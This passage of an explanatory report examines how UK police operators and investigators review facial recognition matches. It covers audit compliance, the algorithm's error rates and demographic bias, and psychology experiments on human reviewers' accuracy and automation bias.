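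An investigator may also trust a match because the operator has already checked it. If the investigator assumes that check was careful, a second review adds little. Greater Manchester Police had neither a policy for using the national database nor defined roles for the people involved, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. The ICO therefore gave the force only a "limited" rating for retrospective searches. In a force like that, each reviewer could easily assume that the other was responsible for checking the match properly.

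### How few forces audited their searches

Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their retrospective search records, which should reveal at least some of these problems. Most forces in England and Wales could not show that they had done this, according to National Police Chiefs' Council figures reported by LBC.

| Audit return | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than the required number | 10 |
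| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

Only 12 of the 43 forces are therefore known to have met the requirement. Some of the 22 with missing or incomplete returns may have done the work without reporting it properly, but audits that never reached the council provide little evidence about officers' habits.

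An audit of 1% also reveals much less in a small force than in a large one. Two forces each made more than 25,000 search requests in the year to March 2026, so they would need to check at least 250 records each. Several others made fewer than 1,000 and would need to check ten at most. If officers in one of these smaller forces mishandled one search in 20, an audit of ten records would miss the problem about 60% of the time.

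Bot Mutiny reported that auditors found some users had submitted blurred probe images or images containing several faces. Those users may have expected too much of the software. They may equally have had no better image and thought a search was worth trying, which would be reasonable if they then treated any match with extra suspicion. Auditors who looked only at the image could not tell which explanation was right.

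### Whether officers could have known how often matches are wrong

It would be unfair to blame officers for misjudging an error rate that nobody had given them. The National Physical Laboratory's test provides the best public figures on the database's algorithm. The Home Office commissioned the test in the winter of 2023 but published the results only in December 2025, though chief constables learned of the short-lived rise in the threshold in November 2024.

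Even the Information Commissioner's Office had not known that the facial recognition software was biased, and it expressed disappointment, according to DIGIT. The Home Office then acknowledged that the software had produced more incorrect matches for Black and Asian people than for white people at some settings, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners described a "concerning in-built bias" in a statement. An investigator who received a match in the summer of 2025 had probably not heard about the bias.

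An officer who read the official *Summary* after December 2025 would still not have learned how often matches are wrong. Its only accuracy figure, over 99%, is for searches in which the right person is in the gallery, but a reader could easily mistake it for the share of matches that are right. The *Summary* gives no figure for wrong candidates and acknowledges only that the algorithm is more likely to include some groups incorrectly "in a limited set of circumstances".

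Other accounts are also easy to misread. A parliamentary research note on the website of Russell Webster, who writes about crime and drugs, says the highest percentage of "false positive identifications" was 9.9%, for Black women. This is the laboratory's rate for searches in which the woman was not in the gallery. Readers could instead take it to mean that 9.9% of all false matches were of Black women, or that 9.9% of the matches returned for Black women were false.

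Officers who knew the average error rate would still misjudge leads for some groups. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.80, an officer who knew that 4% of all leads are wrong would trust leads for Black women too much, since about 13% of those are wrong, and leads for white women too little. Officers can hardly memorise an error rate for every group and threshold, so it makes more sense to reduce the differences between groups in the software than to expect officers to allow for them.

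Officers' experience with the threshold was also hard to interpret. When the council briefly raised it, the share of searches that returned a potential match fell by 42 percentage points, and forces complained of losing leads. In the laboratory's test, the share of people in the gallery whom the algorithm found was only eight percentage points lower at the highest reported threshold, 0.90, than at the lowest, 0.70. If both police settings were in that range and real searches behaved like the test, at least four-fifths of the drop came from searches that had been returning only lookalikes.

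However, real searches may well differ from the test. A still from a shop camera is likely to score lower than the volunteers' photographs did, so the higher threshold may have hidden many culprits. In that case, the forces were right to complain, but the figure of over 99% is too high for ordinary police images. Either explanation gives officers a reason to trust the software less than the official figure suggests. To tell which is right, the council would have needed to find out who a sample of the lost candidates were.

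Metropolitan Police staff told the ICO that they search the national database only when the force's own system, Reveal, returns no match, according to Biometric Update. Reveal has therefore already matched many of the culprits whom a face search could identify before the national search begins.

The effect can be large. In the invented system with a threshold, the culprit was in the gallery in 4,000 of 10,000 searches, and about 7% of leads were wrong. Suppose a local search has already identified 3,000 of those culprits and returned nobody in the other 7,000 searches. With the same software and threshold as before, the national search then produces 950 right leads and 300 wrong ones, so 24% of its leads are wrong. An investigator who had learned to trust local matches would trust the national ones too much.

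Officers who see few matches learn especially little from experience about how often matches are wrong. If 4% of matches are wrong, an investigator who receives ten in a year has about a two-in-three chance of receiving no wrong ones. Even if one is wrong, the investigator may never find out. The operators in South Wales grew sceptical after hundreds of poor alerts, but an investigator in a force that makes fewer than 1,000 searches a year has far fewer chances to learn this way.

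Forces could make up for this by telling officers what happened to earlier matches, but many forces do not know. Biometric Update reported that inspectors found forces often lacked the information to evaluate what retrospective searches contributed to investigations. The inspectors singled out West Yorkshire Police's FaceReveal software as an effective way to manage and analyse searches. Search records would help officers only if they showed whether each match was correct, as well as whether it led to an arrest.

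What officers have learned about the current software may soon be out of date. The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from Idemia for its planned national system, which inspectors want in place by December 2027. The department says that a replacement algorithm has settings at which performance does not vary significantly between groups. If so, officers would have less reason to doubt matches than they do now. Operators would also have to get used to a different scale of similarity scores.

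Researchers could measure overtrust directly by asking officers how many of the next 100 matches they expect to be wrong and comparing the answers with the actual number. They would need to ask about a particular threshold and type of image, since an officer might be right about clear photographs and much too optimistic about blurred ones. The actual number is hard to obtain, but forces could get it by mixing test searches into the ordinary workload, using images of volunteers whose identities they know, only some of whom are in the gallery. The same searches would show which wrong candidates the operators accepted, and whether those who expected the fewest errors also missed the most errors.

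## Passport officers reviewing candidate lists

Psychologists in Australia have run a test much like the one British police forces could run on their own operators. They gave passport staff real search results to review, each arranged so that the psychologists knew the right answer.

The Australian Passport Office compares the photograph on each new application with those of existing passport holders, to catch people applying for a second passport under another name. The software returns the eight most similar faces, and an officer decides whether any of them is the applicant. A police operator reviewing a candidate list does much the same job with a different database.

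### How the test worked

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used photographs of real applicants who had agreed to take part in research. They ran each photograph through the passport office's algorithm and kept the eight closest faces from more than a million passport holders. In half of the lists, they replaced the lowest-scoring face with the applicant's previous passport photograph, which for adults was almost ten years old on average. The other lists contained only lookalikes. The researchers shuffled the faces so that a candidate's position gave no clue.

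Participants either picked a face or said that the applicant was not there. They did not know that half the lists contained the applicant, and they received no feedback on their accuracy. They could make three kinds of mistake: missing an applicant who was on the list, picking someone else from that list, or picking someone from a list without the applicant. In a police search, the first mistake would mean a lost lead, and the other two would point to an innocent person.

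### Wrong on half the lists

In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists. They were wrong on 55% of the lists for adults, 59% for adolescents and young adults, and 61% for children aged six to 13. The children's older photographs had been taken more recently than the adults', but children's faces change faster.

Each list had nine possible answers, so somebody guessing at random would have been right 11% of the time. The students did far better than that, but they still got fewer than half the lists right. Somebody who always answered "not there" would have been right on half of them, without ever catching a fraud or accusing an innocent person.

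David White, who led the research, wrote in UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) that the average person chose the wrong face 40% of the time. He does not say whether that means 40% of all lists. If it does, about three-quarters of the mistakes came from choosing the wrong person and the rest from overlooking the right one.

The second experiment compared 48 students and members of the public, 24 passport officers who checked about 60 such lists a day at work, and seven facial examiners. The examiners were specialists who compared faces in detail when colleagues suspected fraud, and some also gave evidence in court. Each participant had 18 seconds per list. The untrained group was right on 47.6% of lists, the passport officers on 48.1% and the examiners on 69.1%.

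The officers had spent an average of eight years in the job, but those who had served longer were no more accurate. With only 24 officers, the experiment could have missed a small benefit of experience, though probably not a large one. Accuracy among individual passport staff, including the examiners, ranged from 20% to 85%, so a manager could have inferred little about someone's accuracy from their length of service alone.

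The examiners did better mainly because they picked fewer wrong faces. They overlooked the applicant about as often as the other groups did. On lists without the applicant, they wrongly picked someone about 25 percentage points less often than the other groups, or about 250 fewer times per 1,000 lists.

### Why a candidate list is harder than a pair of photographs

The software makes the reviewer's job harder by finding the people who look most like the applicant. A reviewer can reject at a glance a random stranger who differs from the applicant in age, sex or face shape, but the eight most similar faces out of a million have few such obvious differences.

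White and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which people looked for a face among ten others that researchers had selected from a much smaller set. The photographs in that experiment had been taken minutes apart, and people were wrong 30% of the time. The passport photographs were taken years apart, which makes it harder to recognise the right person and explains part of the higher error rate. But people did about as badly on lists that did not contain the applicant. Ageing cannot explain those mistakes, so the lookalikes are the more likely cause.

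People usually find it harder to match faces of an ethnicity other than their own, but participants in the second experiment were slightly more accurate with non-white applicants (52.3%) than with white ones (48.1%). About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software may have found closer lookalikes for white applicants because it had more faces to choose from. The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation, since they had not set out to test it. If it is right, a search of the 19 million photographs on the British national database should produce even closer lookalikes than the passport search did.

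A list also gives the reviewer several chances to make a mistake. Suppose a reviewer has a 5% chance of mistaking any one lookalike for the person sought. If the judgements were independent, the chance of accepting at least one of eight lookalikes would be 34%. Real judgements are not independent, because reviewers compare the candidates with each other, but the risk still grows with the number of faces.

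Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, varied the length of the candidate list. With 100 faces, reviewers picked the wrong person more often, found the right one less often, and were slower and less confident. This was true of both experienced and inexperienced reviewers.

Police lists can be that long. In evidence to the UK Parliament in 2021, White, Towler and colleagues explained in *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications* that a poor image makes the software less likely to rank the right person first, so operators sometimes review more than 100 faces to avoid missing that person. A long list adds little when the image is sharp. The algorithm in the National Physical Laboratory's test almost always ranked the right person first, so nearly every extra face would only have added a chance of error. A long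 list makes more sense for a blurred still, but the reviewer then has less detail to distinguish the culprit from the other candidates.

Heyer and colleagues also found that people tended to reach correct answers quickly and to start guessing when their search failed. So an operator who picks a face after going through the list several times should probably be less sure of it than one who noticed the likeness immediately. Police could record how long the operator took, but quick answers can also be wrong.

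### Finding officers who are good at it

Because accuracy varies so much between people, an employer can improve its reviews by testing staff and giving the work to the most accurate. *Selecting police super-recognisers* describes how the New South Wales Police Force did this. Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces.

The force invited about 17,000 staff to take three online tests of matching and remembering unfamiliar faces, and about 1,600 completed all three. *Selecting police super-recognisers* (Dunn, Towler and colleagues, 2023) found that the average officer scored within one percentage point of the public on two of the tests. Officers did better on the third, scoring 89.5% against the public's 81.3%, possibly because they were more motivated or because the published norm for the public was too low. The participants were volunteers, so officers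 who thought they were bad with faces may not have taken part.

The researchers then looked for people who scored at least 1.7 standard deviations above the norm, as about one person in 22 does on a typical test. Fifty-four people averaged that high across the three tests, and 38 of them came to the laboratory for further testing. Only 15 of the 54 scored that high on every test, and 11 of those 15 were among the 38. The 38 also took the passport candidate list test. Seven super-recognisers from the general public took the same test in a study by Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*.

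| Group | People tested | Lists judged correctly | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% | White and colleagues |
| Passport officers | 24 | 48.1% | White and colleagues |
| Police with a high average score | 38 | 65.4% | Dunn and colleagues |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% | White and colleagues |
| Police with high scores on all three tests | 11 | 73.4% | Dunn and colleagues |
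| Super-recognisers from the public | 7 | 76% | Towler and colleagues |

The 11 officers with high scores on all three tests are also in the group of 38. The order of the last four groups is uncertain because they are so small. For example, seven examiners were tested, so the average for examiners in general could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 85%. But the gap between these groups and ordinary passport officers is large, and it appears in all three studies.

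Selecting skilled reviewers reduces mistakes but does not come close to eliminating them. Even the best group in the table was wrong on about a quarter of the lists. On another test, which paired selfies with passport photographs, the police super-recognisers were wrong 20% of the time on average and the best of them 8%, according to UNSW's *How psychologists helped NSW Police find super-recognisers in its ranks*.

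A single round of tests is also an unreliable way to choose reviewers. In the laboratory, 12 of the 38 no longer reached the super-recogniser level for either matching or memory, though all but two still beat the average student. Some had probably been lucky the first time. The 11 with high scores on every test held up better, so a force should use several tests and choose only people who do well on all of them.

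### Confidence and mistakes

Super-recognisers and facial examiners are about equally accurate, but they make different mistakes. Towler and colleagues gave both groups a test that European forensic laboratories use to check their staff. The test has 20 pairs of photographs, 13 of the same person and seven of different people. Participants rate each pair from −5 (very strong support for different people) to 5 (very strong support for the same person).

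The researchers scored participants by the chance that they would rate a random same-person pair higher than a random different-person pair. Guessing would score 50%. The examiners scored 91%, the super-recognisers 88% and ten algorithms an average of 87.6%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. A comparison group with no experience of the work scored 76.2%. Most of that group, 65 of 106, were Metropolitan Police officers.

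Super-recognisers were often confident when they were wrong, and nearly a third of their errors were ratings of 4 or 5 given to pairs of different people. The 16 examiners gave no such ratings in their 112 judgements of different-person pairs, but a true rate of 2% or 3% could easily produce no cases in a sample that small. Examiners called about 9% of all pairs inconclusive, whereas super-recognisers almost never did.

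Super-recognisers who worked for the police leaned further towards "same person" than those from the general public, so police work alone evidently had not made them cautious. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a study led by researchers at NIST, also found that super-recognisers gave mostly very confident answers, though both groups had some insight into their own accuracy.

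Towler and colleagues suggest that super-recognisers should review the software's candidates first and examiners should then check the likely matches. They argue that further investigation can often quickly correct a super-recogniser's false match. That depends on investigators making further enquiries, and HMICFRS found that some British investigators did not always make enough. Investigators might be less likely to make them if a colleague known to be exceptional with faces is very confident about a match.

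An earlier comparison led by NIST, *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018), shows that a job title is weak evidence of skill at matching faces. It tested 184 people on 20 difficult pairs of faces. Professional face examiners, face reviewers and super-recognisers all did better than students. The reviewers' result differs from that of the Australian passport officers, who also checked faces at work but did no better than students. The 53 fingerprint examiners, who also compare patterns but had no training with faces, did worse than the face specialists. According to UNSW, scores within each group ranged from close to guessing to perfect or nearly perfect.

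The researchers also found that combining ratings could give more accurate results than any individual. NIST reported that one examiner combined with the best of four algorithms was more accurate than two examiners combined. The algorithms dated from 2015 to 2017, and newer ones are much better, so the study's comparison between people and machines is out of date. The benefit of combining ratings depended on the examiner and the algorithm judging the faces separately, whereas a police reviewer starts from faces that the software has already chosen.

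Experts can also make serious mistakes. Police investigating a series of American bank robberies arrested Steve Talley after his estranged ex-wife identified him in CCTV footage. According to UNSW, an FBI facial examiner later supported the identification. Talley, who was not the robber, spent almost two months in maximum security detention.

### What training achieves

White and colleagues told Parliament that some training methods improve accuracy, but by much less than selecting the right people. They added that commercial courses often make no difference, even when the people who take them give them good reviews. The examiners' results may therefore not be a good reason for police to send their operators on a course.

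The examiners might have been naturally good with faces. The passport office had no formal test for choosing them, but people who were good at the work may have been more likely to stay. White and colleagues could not separate this from the effect of training.

Examiners seem to have learned to compare faces feature by feature, which takes time. Towler and colleagues compared results from a test in which people saw each pair of faces for either two or 30 seconds. Super-recognisers were already much better than students after two seconds, while examiners were no better than students after two seconds but clearly better after 30. If examiners relied only on natural ability, they should have had an advantage after two seconds too, as the super-recognisers did. On the forensic laboratories' test, examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on 20 pairs, against 1.1 hours for super-recognisers.

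Examiners also work alongside other specialists and discuss difficult cases. White and colleagues point to other research showing that feedback and working in groups improve face matching. Most operators get much less of both. A passport officer who overlooks a fraudster will probably never hear about it, which may be why years in the job made no difference.

A refresher course could correct the legal mistakes that the Home Office survey found among British database users, which is reason enough to run one. The course is unlikely to make them much better at telling faces apart. Forces would do better to improve face matching by testing their operators and reassigning those who score badly.

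### Reviewers who see faces as the software does

Selecting the best reviewers could have a drawback if they see the same likenesses as the software. In *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) compared how nearly 4,000 people and six facial recognition systems judged the similarity of faces. People who scored highest on a standard face recognition test agreed most with the algorithms, according to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026).

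This is partly good news for police, because a high similarity score usually reflects a likeness that skilled people also see. But a reviewer can catch the software's mistakes only by judging those faces differently. If the algorithm gives two strangers a high score and a strong reviewer also finds them alike, the reviewer's approval adds less evidence than it appears to. Dobolyi also warned that the average person may be no better than a particular algorithm.

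Towler and colleagues, by contrast, found that on pairs showing different people, the more alike an algorithm rated two faces, the less alike people tended to find them, including super-recognisers and examiners. If that were generally true, a good reviewer would be well placed to catch false matches. However, the test had only seven such pairs, the correlation was weak (an average of −0.19), and the algorithms were older open-source ones. The larger study is probably a better guide to how people and software judge likeness in general, but it did not measure how many of a police system's false matches a skilled reviewer would reject.

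Weak reviewers disagree with the software more often, but that is not a reason to prefer them. Much of their disagreement is likely to be error, so they would also reject more correct matches.

Agreement between people and algorithms also sometimes differed between Black and white faces, and this difference varied by system. The University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* found that the race of the person judging mattered too. A force that changes its software therefore cannot assume that its reviewers will catch the same mistakes as before.

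### From passport photographs to CCTV stills

Detectives are probably no better at this than passport officers. Robertson, Noyes and colleagues (2016) note in *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers* that police officers have done as poorly as the general public on standard tests. German Federal Police officers who check passports at airports also make mistakes and vary widely in ability, according to *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*.

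The figure of about 50% is for people choosing from a list, so it does not mean that British detectives misjudge half of their matches. A British investigator usually sees only the candidate whom the operator has accepted. The British threshold may also leave far fewer than eight candidates on the list, or none.

Detectives can also take longer than the students in the first experiment, who had no fixed limit for each list but completed all 300 in 50 minutes, an average of about ten seconds each. An operator working on a robbery can spend an hour on a single face. Extra time clearly helps examiners, but these experiments do not show how much it would help an ordinary officer.

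The share of lists that contain the right person also affects how often a reviewer's choice is correct. It was half in the experiment, but one estimate puts passport fraud at about one application in 400, and the share in police searches may also be low. Suppose the culprit appears on 100 of 1,000 lists, and a reviewer finds him on half of those but picks an innocent person from 40% of the others. The reviewer would pick 50 culprits and 360 innocent people, not counting wrong choices on the lists that contain the culprit. Real operators who see many lists without a match probably become more reluctant to choose, as those in South Wales seem to have done. That would protect innocent people, but it would also make operators more likely to miss a culprit who is on the list.

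Image quality is the clearest reason to expect police to do worse. Passport photographs have to meet strict standards, which few stills from a shop camera would. A custody photograph may be more recent than a ten-year-old passport picture, which would make the comparison easier. The four Metropolitan Police super-recognisers whom Robertson and colleagues tested did much better than ordinary people on both clear and degraded photographs, which suggests that skill with clear images carries over to poor ones. Noyes and Moreton (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face Identification*, report that examiners and professional teams also have an advantage with masked faces.

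Below some resolution, an image contains too little information for an ordinary reviewer. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) measured resolution by the number of pixels between the eyes. At ten pixels, people were right 50.7% of the time, about the same as guessing, but their average confidence was 77%. At five pixels, accuracy fell to 35.9% and confidence only to 70.7%. An operator's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a still is good enough to use. A force could instead set a minimum number of pixels between the eyes for operators to check before running a search.

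## Experiments that showed reviewers the system's verdict

The passport experiments measured how often reviewers chose the wrong face, but they could not measure whether the software's ranking influenced reviewers, because the researchers hid it. To find out whether reviewers correct the software or follow it, researchers have to show them its answer and see whether their decisions change.

Several teams have asked participants whether two photographs of unfamiliar faces show the same person. Before participants answer, they see the word "same" or "different" beside the photographs, presented as a recognition system's verdict. Some of the verdicts are wrong, so the researchers can compare participants' accuracy with a correct verdict, an incorrect verdict and no verdict.

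A police reviewer is in a similar position, except that police software puts forward only likely matches, so the reviewer in effect always sees "same". The results most directly relevant to innocent suspects therefore come from trials in which participants saw two different people wrongly labelled "same".

### Ability and willingness

A reviewer who accepts more wrong matches once she can see the system's verdicts may have become worse at telling faces apart, perhaps because the label distracts her from the photographs. Or she may tell faces apart as well as before but need less resemblance before she says "same".

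Signal detection theory separates these explanations with two rates. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of same-person pairs that she calls "same", and the false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of different-person pairs that she calls "same". If her ability drops, her hit rate falls and her false alarm rate rises. If she becomes more willing to say "same", both rates rise.

Psychologists convert each rate to a position on the normal curve, written *z*, and calculate

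sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Sensitivity is zero for someone who is guessing and rises with ability. The criterion is zero for someone with no bias, positive for someone who leans towards "different" and negative for someone who leans towards "same". A reviewer with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has a sensitivity of about 1.7 and a criterion of zero. If her rates move to 88% and 31%, her sensitivity is still about 1.7, but her criterion falls to −0.34. She can tell faces apart as well as before, but she now accepts about 50% more innocent people as matches.

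A police force could make up for a loss of ability with better images or better reviewers, but a shift in willingness calls for changing what reviewers see before they decide.

### Ignoring the label and checking it

*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports three experiments motivated by airport passport gates, where officers supervise software that compares travellers with their passports. Each experiment was run at the University of Kent with 30 students. Every student judged 210 pairs of faces, 195 of which showed the same person, alongside labels giving the system's verdict. In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% read "unresolved", which left the student to decide without help.

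The researchers told the first group to ignore the labels. They told the second group that most labels were right but some were wrong, so it was important to check each pair carefully. The table shows how often the students were correct.

| Instruction | Pair shows | Right label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the label | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the label | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
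| Check the label | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check the label | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The labels affected even the students who were trying to ignore them. The effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.13 in the first experiment and 0.30 in the second, so the labels accounted for 13% and 30% of the variation not explained by other factors in the analysis.

The second group was warned that the machine makes mistakes and asked to look carefully, which is much the same instruction as police guidance gives reviewers. These students accepted a pair of different people 31% of the time when the label read "unresolved" and 52% of the time when it wrongly read "same", so the instruction did not stop the wrong labels from misleading them. The labels seem to have influenced this group more than the group told to ignore them, although the difference between the two groups on wrongly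 labelled pairs could be due to chance.

The third experiment first built up students' trust in the labels. No label was wrong until the final third of the task, and during the first third the students also learned after each answer whether they had been correct. In the final third, accuracy with a wrong label was 25 percentage points lower than with a right one for same-person pairs, and 39 points lower for different-person pairs. An officer who has seen a long run of good matches is in a similar position. But each student saw only one different-person pair wrongly labelled "same", so the 39-point figure is based on 30 judgements. The finding that trust made people miss more errors is plausible, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

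In the second experiment, the students also rejected 15% of the system's correct labels on same-person pairs and 30% of its correct labels on pairs of different people.

### Verdicts from a person and from a computer

Fysh and Bindemann's results could mean that labels distract people from the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this explanation with 376 paid volunteers in Maryland, leaving 343 after they excluded 33 who failed to match or tell apart well-known celebrities. Each volunteer rated 12 difficult pairs on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. One group saw no verdicts, another saw verdicts said to come from a computer, and a third saw verdicts said to come from a person. The verdicts were right only half the time, so they contained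 no useful information.

When the verdict was "same", volunteers answered "same" for 72% of same-person pairs and 25% of different-person pairs. When it was "different", they did so for 66% and 17%. Both rates moved in the same direction, which suggests that the verdict changed how willing volunteers were to answer "same". The criterion, which measures reluctance to give that answer, was 0.05 with a "same" verdict and 0.27 with a "different" one, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart, was 1.24 with a "same" verdict, 1.38 with a "different" one and 1.39 in the group without verdicts. Those differences could easily be due to chance. The verdicts may have slightly reduced volunteers' ability, but the result can be explained without such a loss.

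The effect was modest, with the average rating moving by 0.39 of a point on the seven-point scale. The shift of "a full step" that the paper also describes applies to the middle of the scale, where people were unsure. Volunteers who saw no verdict accepted 19% of the pairs that showed different people, so a wrong "same" raised wrong acceptances by about six percentage points, compared with 21 points among the Kent students who were checking labels. The Maryland verdicts were less reliable than the Kent ones, which may have given people less reason to follow them.

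It made no difference whether the verdict supposedly came from a person or a computer. More volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify somebody (18%) than computers' ability (8%). But compared with a "different" verdict, a "same" verdict raised the false alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points when it was attributed to a person and by 8.7 points when it was attributed to a computer.

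Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a more general tendency to go along with an earlier answer. In a British retrospective search, the operator's approval is itself a "same" verdict, so hiding the software's score from the investigator would not remove this influence. To avoid it, the investigator would have to judge the faces without knowing the operator's decision.

### Better than before, but worse than the system

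Both studies used invented systems that were not very accurate. The researchers also assigned the systems' errors to pairs without regard to how a real algorithm would score them, whereas a real algorithm makes its mistakes on the closest lookalikes. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) tried to make the system more realistic by using a real algorithm's scores. The algorithm had classified all 168 pairs correctly, so they created errors by changing its answers on the pairs closest to its threshold.

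Their five experiments included 608 adults in the UK, recruited online. Each participant judged 84 pairs alone, then another 84 with the system's verdict or, in the control groups, without it. Nearly all the groups knew how accurate their system was. The table gives the average share of correct answers. The last column gives the gain in sensitivity as Cohen's *d*, the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains. Cohen's *d* is a different measure from *d′*.

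| System's accuracy | Feature of the condition | People alone | People with verdicts | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Verdict only | 75.5% | 83.5% | 0.91 |
| 97.6% | Verdict and similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% | 1.28 |
| 92.9% | Accuracy stated | 76.6% | 84.0% | 1.09 |
| 92.9% | Accuracy not stated | 74.3% | 81.2% | 0.71 |
| 90.5% | System wrong on easy pairs | 75.3% | 82.9% | 0.96 |
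| 90.5% | System wrong on hard pairs | 76.5% | 83.1% | 0.83 |
| 54.8% | Accuracy stated | 73.9% | 73.6% | No clear change |
| 54.8% | Accuracy not stated | 76.0% | 75.0% | No clear change |

Every accurate system made its users much more accurate, but in all six of those conditions, people using the system still did worse than the system alone. In the first row, a participant who always accepted the system's verdict would have made two mistakes in 84 pairs, while the average participant made about 14. At most two of those can have come from accepting the system's errors, so the other 12 or so came from overruling it when it was right. These participants trusted the system too little, even though the researchers had truthfully told them that it was right 97.6% of the time.

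Anyone who sometimes follows a verdict that is nearly always right will score higher, so the rise in sensitivity does not mean that people became better at seeing faces. Howard and colleagues' verdicts contained no information about the pair, so the same tendency to follow them shifted only the criterion.

People also failed to catch the system's errors. In the first experiment, an incorrect verdict of "same" lowered accuracy on pairs of different people by 15 percentage points, or 12 after allowing for the change in the control group. This estimate is rough because it is based on only two pairs.

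In the last experiment, one version of the system was wrong only on pairs that about 89% to 99% of people judge correctly without help. Carragher and Hancock predicted that participants would correct those obvious mistakes, follow the system elsewhere and so beat it. Instead, accuracy on the easy pairs fell when the verdict was wrong, and the group was again less accurate than the system. This suggests that people notice fewer obvious mistakes after seeing the system's verdict, although officials often justify human review by saying that a person will notice a blunder that a machine cannot.

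Verdicts influenced people most on the hardest pairs, improving their accuracy when the verdicts were right and reducing it when they were wrong. Carragher and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Barragan and others in which verdicts swayed people more when the faces were masked. Reviewers are therefore likely to rely on the software most when the image is poor, which is also when the software is more likely to be wrong.

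The results for the poor system, in the last two rows of the table, are more encouraging. It was right barely more than half the time but did not clearly harm its users' performance, even when the researchers had said only that it would be right on "most" trials. Participants never learned which answers were correct, so they must have worked out from the faces that the system was unreliable. Reviewers seem able to discount software that is often wrong, but they would get far less practice at this with software that is wrong once in 200 matches.

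### What trust gains and what it costs

In the later experiment by Carragher and colleagues, trusting an accurate system more brought larger gains but also had a drawback. The 160 participants, members of the public in the United States, judged 40 pairs of faces alone and 40 with the system's verdicts, which were right 95% of the time. On average, they judged 82.2% of pairs correctly when working alone and 91.3% when shown the verdicts.

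Before seeing the verdicts, 130 participants said they trusted the system to help them. Their median gain was 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who did not trust it. The researchers also subtracted each person's confidence in their own ability from their trust in the system. People with higher results tended to achieve more of the possible improvement, with a moderate correlation of 0.32.

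The people who trusted the system were worse at catching its mistakes. Each participant saw two pairs with wrong verdicts. Those who trusted the system answered an average of 1.06 correctly, compared with 1.33 for those who did not. Without verdicts, the two groups had scored almost the same on pairs of this kind, at 1.55 and 1.57. The comparison was exploratory and one group was small, so the difference between 1.06 and 1.33 might not be reliable. The evidence that both groups did worse when shown wrong verdicts is stronger.

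These results can be scaled up to 1,000 pairs, of which the system judges 950 correctly and 50 wrongly.

| Who decides | Mistakes on the 950 pairs the system gets right | Mistakes on the 50 pairs the system gets wrong | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 167 | 11 | 178 |
| People who see the verdict | 65 | 22 | 87 |
| The system alone | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Showing people the system's verdict roughly halves their mistakes overall but doubles their mistakes on the pairs that the system gets wrong. A police force that measured only overall accuracy would see a clear success, even though its reviewers would be about twice as likely to confirm a wrong match to an innocent person.

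The reviewer corrects 28 of the system's 50 mistakes but overrules 65 of its correct answers. Review is worthwhile only if leaving a machine error in place is more than about 2.3 times as bad as overruling a correct answer. That is easy to accept in a criminal investigation, because a wrongful arrest is usually much worse than a lost lead. But review becomes harder to justify as the system improves. If the system were right 99% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would correct about six of its 10 mistakes and overrule about 68 correct answers, so a machine error would have to be about 12 times as bad for review to be worthwhile. In practice, people would probably overrule a better system less often but also catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

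Reviewers with the same total score can differ in how well they catch the system's errors. Thirty-seven participants scored exactly 95% with the system's help. Eight of them accepted every verdict, including both wrong ones, and so added nothing as a safeguard. Another eight corrected both wrong verdicts but overruled two right ones. A force could tell such reviewers apart only with test searches whose answers it knows.

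Fifteen people got all 40 pairs right with the system's help. Some luck was involved, since they had averaged 86.2% alone. But the people who matched or beat the system tended to be fairly good at the task without it, and people who trusted the system more also scored higher with its help. Reviewers need enough trust in the system to accept its correct answers and enough skill to reject its wrong ones.

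Overconfidence does not obviously explain why people overruled the system so often. After the first 40 pairs, participants guessed that they had been right 64% of the time, well below their actual 82%, and that the system had been right 88% of the time. They predicted that with its help they would be right 81.5% of the time on average, and only 12 of the 160 expected to beat it. Many people seem to have expected their involvement to make the results worse than the system's alone, but they overruled it anyway. This is likely because they decided one pair at a time. Someone can accept that the system is better on average and still think it is wrong about a particular pair, for example because the noses look different.

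### Changing what reviewers are told

Reviewers might make better use of a good verdict if they were told more about it. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments, using the real mistakes of a publicly available algorithm that was right on 92.9% of pairs.

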